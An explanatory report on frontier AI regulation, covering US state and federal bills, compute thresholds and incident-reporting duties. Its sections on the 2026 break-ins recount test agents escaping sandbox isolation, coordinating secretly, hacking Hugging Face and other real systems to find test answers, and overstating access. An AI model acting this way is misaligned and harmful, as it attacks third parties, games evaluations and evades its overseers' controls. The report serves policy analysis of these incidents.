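# Strict rules for developers and users of very large AI models, including bans on malicious use by states

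## What the rules are about and why they are proposed

Frontier AI regulation covers the laws, bills and proposals that would bind developers of the most capable general-purpose AI models, the people and organisations that use those models, and the governments that might use them against other countries. Most of it dates from the past three years. California, New York and Illinois have laws that require the largest developers to publish safety plans and report serious incidents. Several bills in Congress would go further and let a federal official block a model. The rules for governments start from older international law, which limits what one state may do to another, whatever tool it uses.

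### From training run to user

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models of its time. It is a very large set of numbers, called weights, that determine what the model produces from a given input. To set the weights, the developer trains the model to predict the next token (a word or part of a word) in huge quantities of text and computer code, adjusting the weights slightly after each guess so that later guesses improve. Further rounds of training often use reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and behaviour that scores well is strengthened. A trained model can also run as an agent, using software that lets it execute code or open web pages over many steps without a person approving each one.

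A model's weights are stored in a file, and anyone who has a copy, including a thief, can run the full model. A developer that publishes an open-weight model, which anyone can download, cannot recall it later.

In *Frontier AI Regulation*, an early white paper, Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues (2023) define frontier models as highly capable models that "could" have abilities dangerous enough to threaten public safety. They say "could" because many of the precautions they propose would apply before anyone knows whether a given model is dangerous. They exclude narrow systems, such as a program that only designs toxic molecules, which they think more targeted laws would suit better. They concede that their definition is too imprecise for a statute. Lawmakers have mostly used a compute threshold instead, an amount of training computation above which the rules apply.

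There are usually other companies between a model's developer and its users. A cloud provider owns the data centres and rents out the computing power, first to train the model and then to run it. A software firm may build the model into its own product, such as an accounting package, by sending requests to the developer's servers. If the model's weights are open, a user with enough hardware can run it at home without these companies, and the developer can't see how it is used.

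A government can train its own model, own the data centres, buy access for its ministries or army, or sign up as an ordinary customer under a front company's name. So a duty placed on developers alone does little to restrain an intelligence service that has already downloaded a model's weights.

### Four kinds of rule

Registration and reporting rules oblige a developer to tell a regulator that it exists, what it is building and what has gone wrong, but not to wait for an answer. Licensing makes an activity unlawful until a regulator approves it. The two can look alike. *From Voluntary Engagement to Mandatory Access*, an analysis by the law firm King & Spalding, describes a 2026 bill from Senator Mark Warner under which developers would have to give the National Security Agency access to a frontier model at least 21 days before release. They would not need the government's approval or have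 to fix whatever the agency found. Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced a licensing bill in September 2025. According to Nextgov's *Senators propose federal approval framework for advanced AI systems going to market* (2025), a developer that deployed a large enough model without federal clearance would pay $1 million for every day it operated.

A prohibition bans a particular use of a model, such as shutting down another country's power grid, but not the model itself. It applies to the user, who may be a government. Under liability rules, someone who is harmed can sue, and a judge or jury decides who pays. Reason (2025) pointed to two lawsuits over teenagers who took their own lives after forming intimate attachments to chatbots, and suggested the cases might clarify whether AI companies owe a duty of care.

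Suppose a new model can find and exploit flaws in the software that runs a town's water pumps. Under a licensing rule, the developer must satisfy a regulator before release that the model will refuse requests to do this or that monitoring will catch them. If it can't, it may not release the model. Under a reporting rule, the regulator learns of the test result and can warn the water company, but can't delay the release. A prohibition makes attacking the pumps a crime, though enforcing it depends on the police finding the attacker. Liability lets the town sue the developer after the water has stopped, and that prospect should make the developer more careful beforehand.

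A regulator that acts early will sometimes hold back a model that would never have hurt anyone. Liability mostly avoids this problem, but it depends on a defendant whom the courts can reach and who can afford the damages. The harms that the strictest bills address may be too large for any defendant to pay for. The FRONTIER Act, a House bill of July 2026, deals with "catastrophic risk", which the *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Rep. Lori Trahan's office defines as a foreseeable risk that a model materially contributes to at least 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident.

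### Misuse, loss of control and competition

The bill's definition covers a model helping someone with a chemical, biological, nuclear or cyber weapon. It also covers a model escaping its developer's control, or doing something that amounts to a cyberattack or theft without meaningful human oversight. Supporters of strict rules usually cite both dangers.

Hackers whom Anthropic identified as a Chinese state-sponsored group have already misused its model Claude in an espionage campaign. Futurism's *You're a Red Teamer, Claude* quotes the company's assessment that the work would have taken a human team vast amounts of time. It also notes that Claude sometimes reported access it did not have, so the hackers had to check its work. Models have improved a good deal since then, and criminal gangs with far less money and staff than a state can use them too.

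Anderljung and colleagues explain why ordinary product safety law may work poorly for very large AI models. Dangerous abilities can appear without warning and go undetected in testing. Users find ways around the safeguards on a released model. Copies also spread through theft or publication to people who remove the safeguards.

Competition is another reason for the rules, because a developer that spends three extra months on testing lets its rivals gain that time. In a statement carried by Capitol Releases, Blumenthal complained that AI companies had "rushed to market" with products that often lacked basic testing. Schiff (2026), in *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands*, welcomes the largest companies' own requests for regulation but argues that only legislation can bind every company, including the unwilling. Anderljung and colleagues, who included staff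 of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft, reached a similar view in 2023, calling self-regulation a useful first step that would probably not be enough.

### The break-ins of mid-2026

In July 2026 models under test at OpenAI broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets for other developers. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) gives the fullest account. OpenAI was measuring how well several models could hack, with reduced safeguards, on virtual computers that it meant to keep off the internet. Agents working on separate tasks got around that isolation, left messages for one another, reached the internet and searched other companies' servers for the test answers. Over several days, without any human directing them to, they entered Hugging Face's systems and parts of OpenAI's own research network.

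The details make it look more like cheating that got out of hand than a plot. Of the 898 tasks in the test, OpenAI's models had never solved 198, and those 198 made up 93% of the tasks that came up on the agents' message board. Most agents already had the right answer but carried on because they had read in a public description of the test that the answer alone might not count. OpenAI's version of the test did not apply that check. Some agents declined to take part and wrote in their reasoning that the activity was unethical.

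OpenAI's own lapses also contributed. In late May, one of its teams had seen an agent using the message board and reaching the internet, but nobody grasped what it meant. The company also had monitoring software that it had not switched on for these tests. A later trial on the records showed that the software would have alerted security staff more than a day before the breach. Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on 16 July, and OpenAI traced it to its own models four days later.

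*OpenAI says its AI model went rogue and hacked startup* (Fatimah, 2026) reported that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, called the intrusion a "significant security incident". By late August the company was calling it a "warning shot". It had paused reinforcement learning on its newest models, at what it described as significant cost, and its largest planned run was still on hold. OpenAI never intended to release the research model behind most of the intrusion, so a rule that applied only at release would not have covered it.

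The news prompted Anthropic to review more than 141,000 of its own test runs. Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026) reported on 30 July that the review had found three incidents, and Anthropic later found a fourth. In each one, the model's instructions described a simulation with no internet access, but a set-up mistake had left the connection open. Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to a public software library. Fifteen systems installed it, and the model used credentials from one of them to enter a security company's database. Claude Opus 4.7 identified its target in its reasoning as a real company but attacked anyway, assuming the company was part of the exercise.

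Anthropic at first attributed this to an operational failure in which the models mistook the real internet for a simulated one. In a fuller assessment that September, it withdrew that explanation and blamed "biased reasoning" and "recklessness" in the models. Its researchers had replayed the Mythos 5 run with increasingly strong signs that the systems were real, and the model stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. In a simulated copy of the scenario, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with roughly 30% for two newer models. Anthropic is unsure how far those figures apply to the real world.

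Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) mentions a separate case in which the UK AI Security Institute deliberately gave Mythos 5 internet access, and the model took a series of unauthorised actions online.

All of these models were working on hacking exercises with the usual protections off, and Anthropic thinks such behaviour is unlikely in ordinary use. But the incidents show that a current model can break into a real company that no person chose as a target, a possibility that used to be speculative.

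### The case for waiting

Critics of strict rules worry mostly about timing. *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), from the American Enterprise Institute, a Washington think tank, argues for starting with mandatory transparency because the technology changes faster than prescriptive rules can. A law that requires a particular safety test may keep developers running it long after it has stopped detecting anything, using staff who could have been designing a better one. Delaying a model also harms the people it would have helped, for instance in medicine or research, and this harm is rarely reported in the news. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* reports a related worry that burdensome rules would weaken American companies against foreign rivals.

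Some supporters of regulation partly agree. One backer of the FRONTIER Act said in a statement carried by Capitol Releases that writing perfect rules and "freezing them in place won't work", and preferred a market of private verifiers answerable for results. Others deny that safety and speed conflict. Mark Beall of the AI Policy Network says "Brakes are the reason cars go fast" in *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (2026), from Rep. Ted Lieu's office. This is a prediction about customers' trust, and he offers no evidence for it.

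One argument for legislating is that governments without a suitable law will use an unsuitable one. In June 2026, the US Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw two models. LawAI, a legal research institute, argues that using powers not designed for AI in this way gives the company no due process, and that Congress should therefore legislate.

### From licensing proposals to blocking powers

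The first wave of proposals came in 2023. Anderljung and colleagues listed licensing among the options, and in September Sens. Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley proposed a framework for licensing under an independent oversight body. Congress did not enact it.

US states acted first, by requiring disclosure. California's SB 53, enacted in 2025, requires developers to publish safety plans and report critical safety incidents, and New York and Illinois followed with similar laws. In July 2025, the Senate voted 99 to 1 against a moratorium on state AI laws, according to the Future of Privacy Forum.

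The bills of 2026 added the power to stop a model. The FRONTIER Act would let the Commerce Secretary suspend a model that presents an imminent catastrophic risk. The AI Kill Switch Act, which Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran introduced on 23 July, would require developers to keep a working way to shut down their models and would let the Homeland Security Secretary order them to use it. Its sponsors cited the Hugging Face break-in, but Virtualization Review's *Just Before Hugging Face Breach, 'AI Kill Switch' Bill Was Introduced* (2026) points out that the draft is dated 13 July, before the incident became public. Stan's *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (2026) reports that in September Senate negotiators were also seeking a power to block models and a duty of care for AI companies. Saxena's *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (2026) found that none of the eleven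 had reached the House floor by then.

*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares three federal proposals that were competing by early December. All three would set up a new regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models. Only Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act amounts to full licensing. The SAFE AI Act would place government evaluators inside companies and make developers liable for unintended actions their models take against outsiders. The revised FRONTIER Act would set no binding federal safety standards.

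California's legislators returned to the subject the same month. The *ASSURE Act* page (2026), from Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan's office, says SB 53 should be amended so soon because it was unclear whether any of the past year's incidents, including the Hugging Face attack, had met the law's reporting threshold, and because much of what the public knew came from companies' voluntary disclosures. CBS News' *California AG, state senator, introduce bill to strengthen AI guardrails* (2026) describes another bill that would put "speed limits" on AI development. Mowshowitz (2026), in *RTFB*, endorses both the ASSURE Act and SB 27, a California bill that could cap how fast models' abilities advance. He writes that he would not have backed SB 27 a year earlier because he feared officials would apply it badly or too aggressively, but he now thinks the risk is worth taking.

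## Deciding which models and developers are covered

Any rule for frontier models needs a test to separate them from the many thousands of ordinary models, and laws and bills use five kinds. A compute threshold is based on the number of arithmetic operations used to train the model. A revenue test is based on the developer's sales, and a spending test on what the developer pays for AI research and development. A capability test measures what the finished model can do. The fifth kind is designation, in which an agency names the model or company that is covered, usually after considering several of these facts together.

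The California Department of Technology must advise the legislature on SB 53's definitions every year, starting by January 2027. Its *Transparency in Frontier AI Act* page sets out the criteria for that advice. Developers should be able to tell early, ideally before training starts, whether the law applies to them. Determining this should be simple, and outsiders should be able to verify the result. Singer and colleagues (2026), in *Trust but Verify*, describe the choice of which companies to cover as one of the early decisions that will shape how California manages AI risks for years.

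### The lines that laws draw

SB 53 defines a frontier model as a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^26 operations. That total includes later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning as well as the original training run. Anyone who has trained such a model, or has started to, is a "frontier developer". A "large frontier developer" is one that, together with its affiliates, also had more than $500 million in gross revenue in the previous calendar year. Most of the law's duties apply only to large frontier developers. As of October 2025, outside analysts estimated that only a few models exceeded the compute threshold (Carnegie Endowment, 2025).

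Amendments shortly before the bill passed raised the revenue threshold from $100 million to $500 million (Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, 2025). Earlier versions had also let the state's attorney general adjust the definitions. The Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* explains that the final law leaves such changes to the legislature, with the department only advising.

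New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 follow the same design. The Future of Privacy Forum notes that all three US state laws set the compute threshold at 10^26 and use revenue only to decide which developers count as large.

The EU's AI Act sets its threshold ten times lower, at 10^25, and presumes that a general-purpose model above it poses "systemic risk". The developer must notify the European Commission but may argue that its model is an exception. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold, on grounds that include its size, its benchmark results and the number of businesses using it. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* lists the size of covered models as one of four ways in which frontier rules differ in scope, and says that US bills often set a high threshold.

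Mowshowitz points out that California's AB 1, the ASSURE Act of December 2026, would lower the state's threshold to the European figure of 10^25. The bill would also classify developers by spending instead of revenue. Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan's office describes large frontier developers as those that spend more than $100 million a year on frontier AI research and development. The bill would therefore cover more companies. *California bill would place third-party safety auditors in major AI companies* (Washenko, 2026) reports that it would also extend the state's rules further into model development.

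| Law or bill | Compute threshold | Company test for the heavier duties |
| --- | --- | --- |
| EU AI Act | 10^25 (a presumption the developer can contest) | None; the Commission can also designate models |
| California SB 53 | 10^26 | Revenue above $500 million a year |
| New York RAISE Act | 10^26 | Revenue above $500 million a year |
| Illinois SB 315 | 10^26 | Revenue above $500 million a year |
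| California AB 1 (bill) | 10^25 | Spending above $100 million a year on frontier AI research and development |

Revenue and spending tests can classify the same firm differently. A laboratory that has raised billions from investors but sells nothing can train a model as large as any on the market. AB 1 would cover it, but under SB 53 it would be a frontier developer and not a large one, so most of the duties would not apply to it.

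### The three tiers of the FRONTIER Act

The FRONTIER Act, H.R. 9925, combines tests of compute, revenue and spending to decide which developers it covers. One of its sponsors, Rep. Scott Franklin, said in Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026) that "not every AI developer should be regulated the same way". The July 2026 summary from Rep. Lori Trahan's office lists three tiers. The revenue and spending tests cover the preceding 36 months and include affiliates, and each tier includes the duties of the tiers below it.

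| Tier | Compute threshold | Gross revenue over 36 months | AI development spending over 36 months |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Frontier developer | 10^26 | No test | No test |
| Large frontier developer | 10^26 | Above $50 million | At least $1 billion |
| Very large frontier developer | 10^26 | Above $5 billion | At least $10 billion |

The 22 July text of the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) has the same figures. A developer would recalculate its own figures on the first day of each month, so it could move up a tier mid-year. Spending includes security and evaluation as well as training, and a company can't shrink the total by choosing a different accounting treatment. The draft prints the compute threshold as "10✖26", which read literally is 260 operations, and refers to its numbered definitions by letter, but both errors are easy to fix.

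The provision for updating the thresholds is a bigger problem. A new Under Secretary of Commerce would review them at least every two years, taking into account advances in the efficiency of algorithms and hardware, but could only raise the compute threshold. Such advances are a reason to lower it, because they let developers build a given model with less computation. If dangerous models could be trained with less computation than the threshold, Congress would have to pass another law to cover them. These terms are from the bill as introduced in July, and the sponsors have since revised it.

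An earlier draft, the Great American AI Act, required more than $50 million in revenue even for the lowest tier, according to the Future of Privacy Forum. The July text dropped that condition, so a laboratory without sales would count as a frontier developer. It could not become a large frontier developer, however much it spent, because that tier requires both revenue and spending.

### Estimating the computation

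Engineers estimate the computation used in training with a short formula:

C = 6ND

C is the number of operations, N the number of parameters (the weights that make up the model) and D the number of tokens it trains on. The 6 is the approximate number of operations per parameter for each token. Running a token through the model takes about two, a multiplication and an addition, and working out how to adjust each parameter takes about four more. Many current models use only some of their parameters for each token, and for those N counts only the parameters used.

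Take a model with 500 billion parameters, trained on 20 trillion tokens:

6 × (5 × 10^11) × (2 × 10^13) = 6 × 10^25

This amount of training compute is six times the European threshold and a little over half of the one in SB 53. The developer would have to notify the European Commission. AB 1 would also cover it, but the three US state laws and the FRONTIER Act would not.

If the developer doubles the tokens to 40 trillion, the total doubles to 1.2 × 10^26 and the model becomes a frontier model under all of them. It would cross the 10^26 threshold at about 33.3 trillion tokens. Later training also counts, so a developer that stopped at 20 trillion tokens would still pass 10^26 if it then used a little more than 4 × 10^25 operations on reinforcement learning.

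Suppose the developer of the larger version has $400 million in annual revenue and spends $450 million a year on frontier AI research and development, including the cost of training. In California, New York and Illinois, it is a frontier developer but not a large one, because its revenue is under $500 million. AB 1 would classify it as large because of its spending. The FRONTIER Act would also classify it as large, because over three years it has $1.2 billion in revenue and $1.35 billion in spending. If its annual revenue rises to $550 million, it becomes large under SB 53 the following year, even if the model has not changed.

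The compute threshold meets California's criteria fairly well. A developer plans its training run in advance, knows roughly how much computation it will buy, and can easily calculate the total. Outsiders have a harder time checking the figure, because a developer can keep the number of parameters and training tokens secret, leaving analysts to estimate them.

Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law* describes critics' concern about a "regulatory cliff", where companies could avoid the rules by training to just under 10^26 operations or arranging their business to stay below the revenue threshold. In the example, a developer could stay under the compute threshold by stopping at 33 trillion tokens. Brookings does not present this as something companies have done. A developer trying to build the strongest model would give up a good deal to avoid SB 53, which mostly requires disclosure.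 The temptation would be greater for a company well behind the leaders, or if the duties became heavier.

### What the count misses

The computation used to train a model is a proxy for how dangerous it is, and the relation between the two changes as algorithms improve. Reason Foundation's *California's AI law works by staying narrow* cites a historical pattern of algorithmic efficiency doubling about every 16 months. At that rate, a model that takes 10^26 operations to train today would take an eighth of that in four years. A fixed threshold would then miss new models as strong as the ones it was written for, while still covering older, weaker ones.

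Distillation widens the gap. A developer trains a small model on a large model's answers, which gives the small one much of the large one's skill for a fraction of the computation. Training a model with 30 billion parameters on 5 trillion tokens of such answers takes 9 × 10^23 operations, about a hundredth of SB 53's threshold. Under the recitals of the EU's Act, computation spent on producing synthetic training data counts too, but the total might still fall below the Act's threshold of 10^25. If the large model has 500 billion parameters, generating the 5 trillion tokens takes about 5 × 10^24 operations, which brings the total to about 6 × 10^24.

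Another gap is fine-tuning by someone other than the original developer. SB 53 counts a developer's own later training, but a person is a frontier developer only if they have used, or intend to use, the full 10^26 operations themselves. A company that downloads an open-weight model and trains it further to write malicious code has used far less than that, so it is not a frontier developer, whatever the altered model can do. SB 1047, the California bill that Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024, tried to address this with cost thresholds. According to AGORA's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier AI Act (SB 1047)*, it would have covered a model whose training computation cost more than $100 million at average cloud prices, and also a fine-tuned version of a covered model if the fine-tuning cost more than $10 million. Cheaper modifications would still have escaped coverage, and these could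 include removing a model's safeguards.

Finally, none of these thresholds includes the computation a model uses after release. A user can let a model reason at length, try a problem hundreds of times and keep the best attempt, or run many copies together. For the 500-billion-parameter model, a million tokens of reasoning takes about 10^18 operations, a hundred-millionth of the SB 53 threshold. That may be enough for the model to solve a problem it gets wrong when it answers at once.

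### Testing what the model can do

A capability test avoids most of these problems because it measures the ability that worries legislators. The rule would cover a small distilled model that can break into a bank's computer systems but not a huge model that is bad at hacking, regardless of how the developers built them.

The United States began to build a test of this kind in 2026. Executive Order 14409, signed on 2 June, requires the national security agencies to create a classified benchmark for the cyber capabilities of AI models. Under the order's voluntary framework, a developer may ask the government whether an unreleased model is covered. Reddy, in *A Voluntary Licensing Framework for Frontier AI*, points out that because the benchmark is secret, a developer can find this out only by taking part. Reddy also says the framework could become irrelevant because developers do not have to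 take part, but thinks this is unlikely given how the government has treated the leading companies.

There are decent reasons to keep the tasks secret, since public tasks could end up in training data and inflate later scores, and some might be useful to attackers. But this design does very badly on California's three criteria. Developers lose certainty, because they can budget for 10^26 operations before renting any chips but learn a model's hacking score only once they have a model to test, perhaps after spending a billion dollars. Someone refused an exemption could not easily show that the government had scored the model wrongly, and a competitor or journalist could not check the result.

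Even with an open benchmark, a rule would need to specify more than a pass mark. Scores rise when testers give a model better tools, more time or more attempts, so the rule would have to fix those conditions. A model may also cheat, as OpenAI's agents did in the Hugging Face break-in, and a score from such a run doesn't measure what the test's designers intended. A cyber benchmark doesn't test for capabilities relevant to biological weapons, so a full capability test would need a set of benchmarks, each with its own debatable cut-off.

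The European approach looks like a reasonable compromise. The compute threshold gives developers early warning that a model may be covered, and evidence about what the model can do may then bring it under the rules or exempt it. The approach depends on the Commission having staff who can judge that evidence and being willing to designate a model before anything has gone wrong.

### Covering companies instead of models

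A rule could cover any company that does enough frontier AI work, instead of covering individual models. The Hugging Face break-in supports this approach, since it came mostly from an unreleased research model and several of the failures were OpenAI's own. Securing weights, supervising internal agents and handling incidents all depend on how a company works, and they matter for every model it has, including partly trained ones. A company would also remain covered if it distilled its best system into a small model. Companies could also predict more easily whether they will be covered, because they know next year's research budget before they know what next year's model will be able to do.

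The *California AI Accountability and Worker Protection Act*, a proposed ballot initiative, uses many measures to decide which companies it covers. They include a valuation above $10 billion, more than $1 billion raised for AI development, more than $500 million a year in AI research spending, more than 500 employees working on AI, and training computation above 10^26. The initiative also has a separate requirement about what the company's systems can do.

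One objection to rules based on company spending is that small companies can also produce dangerous models. SB 53's findings, in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), acknowledge that smaller developers, or ones behind the frontier, may pose catastrophic risks in future. A spending rule would miss a ten-person firm that had fine-tuned an open-weight model for hacking. Used alone, it would also cover the wrong companies, such as a carmaker that spent a billion dollars on driving software but never trained a general-purpose model. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), whose recommendations shaped SB 53, expressed reservations about general tests of company size. Among measures of cost, it preferred compute, but it advised combining compute with other measures.

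I think the reply shows that a company test isn't enough on its own, but it gives no reason against using one to decide who has the heaviest duties.

SB 53, AB 1 and the FRONTIER Act all use a computation test to decide whether a developer is covered and a financial test to decide how much it must do. The heavier duties apply only to developers that meet both tests. If meeting either test were enough, those duties would also apply to laboratories with no sales and rich companies with small but capable models. They would apply to carmakers too, and regulators would need a way to exempt them.

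## What developers must publish and report

The law mostly requires large frontier developers to write certain documents and then publish them or send them to an official. *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026), by the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine, describes California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 as sharing one core template. Long passages in the three laws match word for word. The EU's AI Act sets a few general duties for models with systemic risk, and a code of practice from July 2025 gives the details. Developers can choose not to sign the code, as Meta did in 2025, but they must then show the European Commission in some other way that they comply with the Act.

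| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 | EU AI Act and code |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Applies from | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2027 | 2 August 2025 |
| Who receives reports | Office of Emergency Services | New office in the Department of Financial Services | Emergency management agency; incidents also go to the attorney general | The Commission's AI Office |
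| Registration | None | Every two years | Every year | Within two weeks of reaching the compute threshold |
| Safety framework | Published | Published | Published, from 1 January 2028 | Sent to the AI Office |
| Release report | Published by release | Published by release | Published by release | Sent to the AI Office by release |
| Risk from internal use | Summary every three months | Summary every three months | Summary every three months | No separate report |
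| Incident report | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm |
| Whistleblower rules | Yes | None | Yes | EU whistleblower directive, from August 2026 |

New York's governor signed the RAISE Act in December 2025 and an amended version in March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, an alert from the law firm Wiley. Illinois's governor signed SB 315 on 6 July 2026, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*. In Europe, the Commission could not enforce the duties until August 2026, and developers of models already on the market in August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

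### Registration and the safety framework

New York's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* forbids a large frontier developer from developing, deploying or operating a frontier model in the state until it has filed a disclosure statement and paid its share of the regulator's costs. Unlike a licensing body, the regulator cannot approve or reject the model. The statement gives the company's names and addresses, three contacts for officials, and its main owners. A private company must name everyone with a stake of 5% or more, while a listed company need only name an owner of half or more. Illinois requires nearly the same statement. California has no register, so its officials must work out for themselves which developers should be filing.

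The safety framework is the central document. Under California's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), it describes how the developer manages "catastrophic risk". The law defines this almost as the FRONTIER Act does (more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, in one incident). The framework must cover ten topics, including how the developer decides that a model's abilities have become dangerous, how it then responds, how it protects unreleased weights, and how it manages models that only its own staff use.

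The developer must follow its framework and review it every year. If it makes a material change, it must publish the new version and the reasons for the change within 30 days. It may redact passages to protect trade secrets or security, but it must describe the kind of material it removed and keep the full text for five years. New York requires the developer to describe "in detail" how it "handles" each topic, while California and Illinois require only a description of how it "approaches" each one, and a court may have to decide how much that difference matters.

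The largest companies had such documents before any law required them. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2024), a comparison by METR, a non-profit that evaluates models, found that every policy it studied set capability thresholds, such as an ability to help develop biological weapons. Each company also committed to test whether its models were approaching those thresholds, and to tighten security and release safeguards if they were. SB 53 made such commitments binding.

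The European code goes further by requiring a developer that signs it to set criteria for acceptable risk and not to proceed with a model that fails them. The developer sends the framework to the AI Office, and the public may see only a summary. European rules also cover more kinds of harm than the American ones, including, as CSIS notes, violations of rights and damage to the environment.

### Released models and internal ones

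A developer must publish a transparency report before or when it releases a new frontier model or a substantially modified version of one. For a developer below the revenue threshold, the report could fit on one page and does not have to discuss the model's dangers. It must give the developer's website, a way to get in touch, the release date, the model's languages and kinds of output, its intended uses and any restrictions. A large frontier developer must also summarize its catastrophic risk assessments, their results and the involvement of outside evaluators. It may put all this in the model card or system card that it would probably have published anyway.

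Illinois's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) requires the summaries to be machine-readable. Developers must publish release reports from January 2027. A large developer's report must summarise assessments made under its safety framework, but Illinois does not require a framework until a year later. This should matter little in practice, because California already requires the same companies to have one.

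None of the three US state laws requires a release report for a model that stays inside the company. Instead, a large frontier developer must send officials a confidential summary of "any assessment" of catastrophic risk from internal use, normally every three months. Because the duty covers only assessments, OpenAI had nothing to summarise under this rule when one of its teams saw an agent reaching the internet in late May 2026, unless somebody had assessed the agent's actions as a catastrophic risk. California lets the developer choose another reasonable schedule by writing to the Office of Emergency Services, while in New York and Illinois the regulator must agree to the change.

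### Incidents and whistleblowers

All three US state laws define a "critical safety incident" as any of the same four events. The first is unauthorised access to a model's weights, or their theft or alteration, that results in death or bodily injury. The second is loss of control of a model that causes death or injury. The third is harm from a catastrophic risk that has materialised. The fourth is a model's use of deception to get around its developer's controls, if this happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows that catastrophic risk has materially increased.

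California gives developers 15 days to report an incident after discovering it. New York and Illinois give them 72 hours from when they know enough to reasonably believe that an incident has occurred, which makes it harder to delay the deadline by continuing to investigate. If an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, all three laws require the developer to tell an appropriate authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. The reports are exempt from public records laws, and officials publish only anonymised annual summaries.

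Similar terms have been hard to define before. In 2022, Congress passed a law on reporting cyber incidents at critical infrastructure. Four years later, officials had still not settled what counts as a reportable incident (Institute for Security and Technology, 2026).

Officials can also learn of problems from employees. SB 53 bars a frontier developer from silencing or punishing a "covered employee" who reports a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, or a breach of the law. The employee can report to the attorney general, federal authorities or certain people inside the company. In court, the employee need only show that the report contributed to the punishment. The developer must then prove, by clear and convincing evidence, that it would have done the same without the report. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal reporting channel and give monthly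 updates to the person who raised the concern.

A covered employee is one whose job includes assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. Winshell (2025) reports in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* that late amendments narrowed this definition. Suppose an engineer who works on billing software notices that a model has obtained credentials it should not have. California's general whistleblower law protects her if she reports a violation of SB 53, but the new protection for reporting a danger that breaks no law does not, because she is not a covered employee. Contractors are not covered employees either. Davis Wright Tremaine lists stronger internal reporting duties among Illinois's additions, although those provisions closely follow California's. New York's act has no whistleblower section.

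### If someone steals the weights

Suppose a large frontier developer operates in all three US states, sells its model in Europe and has signed the code of practice. On Monday 1 March 2027, it discovers that an intruder has copied the full weights of its best model. As far as anyone knows, the intruder has not yet used them.

In California, New York and Illinois, the developer doesn't have to report the theft, because it has not resulted in death or injury and so is not a critical safety incident. The 24-hour rule doesn't apply either, because it covers only events that already meet that definition. The developer would owe these regulators no report even if it were sure that the thief was planning an attack.

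If a developer promised in its own framework to notify the government of a theft, California and New York can hold it to that promise. All three laws prohibit materially false statements about how a developer manages catastrophic risk, so after a theft it can't publicly claim that its weights are secure, but it can stay silent. Data breach or securities rules may require it to tell customers or investors. A security engineer whose job covers this risk could report the theft to California's attorney general if she has reasonable cause to believe that it poses a specific and substantial danger.

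Under the European code, the developer must report the theft whether or not it leads to harm. It must send the AI Office a first report within five days, by 6 March, and updates at least every four weeks until it resolves the matter. It is less clear whether a developer that has not signed the code must report the theft. The Act requires it to report serious incidents "without undue delay", but defines these by the harm they lead to.

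Now suppose criminals use the stolen copy to help make a toxic gas, someone dies, and the developer learns of the connection on 20 April.

| | Theft discovered on 1 March | Death linked to the theft on 20 April |
| --- | --- | --- |
| California | No report due | Office of Emergency Services by 5 May |
| New York | No report due | Department of Financial Services by 23 April |
| Illinois | No report due | Emergency management agency and attorney general by 23 April |
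| EU code of practice | AI Office by 6 March | AI Office by 30 April |

If more people are in immediate danger, the developer must also alert an appropriate authority in the US states by 21 April. Even so, New York officials would first hear of the theft more than seven weeks after the developer did. If they knew earlier, they could use that time to warn likely targets or help trace the copy.

The answer might differ if the model had copied its own weights out of the developer's systems. All three laws count theft by an unsupervised model towards catastrophic risk, and property includes intangible property, so a lawyer could argue that losing weights worth over $1 billion qualifies. The developer would reply that it still has its copy and has lost nothing. The lawyer could not make that argument if a human had stolen the weights.

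The vetoed SB 1047 avoided this gap. It would have required a report within 72 hours of any theft of weights that demonstrably increased the risk of critical harm, whether or not anyone had been hurt. SB 53's whistleblower chapter also has a slightly broader definition, which includes thefts that result in property damage.

### The first year of SB 53

The Hugging Face break-in was the law's first serious test. The state said the incident did not meet the reporting threshold, according to *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026). That reading is defensible, since there were no reported deaths or injuries. Whether the incident falls under the deception category is more debatable. OpenAI's agents had evaded their isolation, but a prosecutor would need to show that they deceived OpenAI to subvert its controls, and that this demonstrated a materially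 greater catastrophic risk.

Pho reports that Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote both bills, thinks Newsom should have signed the earlier one. OpenAI also asked California to strengthen SB 53, a law the company had opposed, as Constantin (2026) points out in *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*. In November, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI, alleging that its lack of safeguards led to the hack (LAist, *California is suing OpenAI over its ‘rogue’ AI agent hack*, 2026). The public may learn more from evidence in that case than from the confidential reports.

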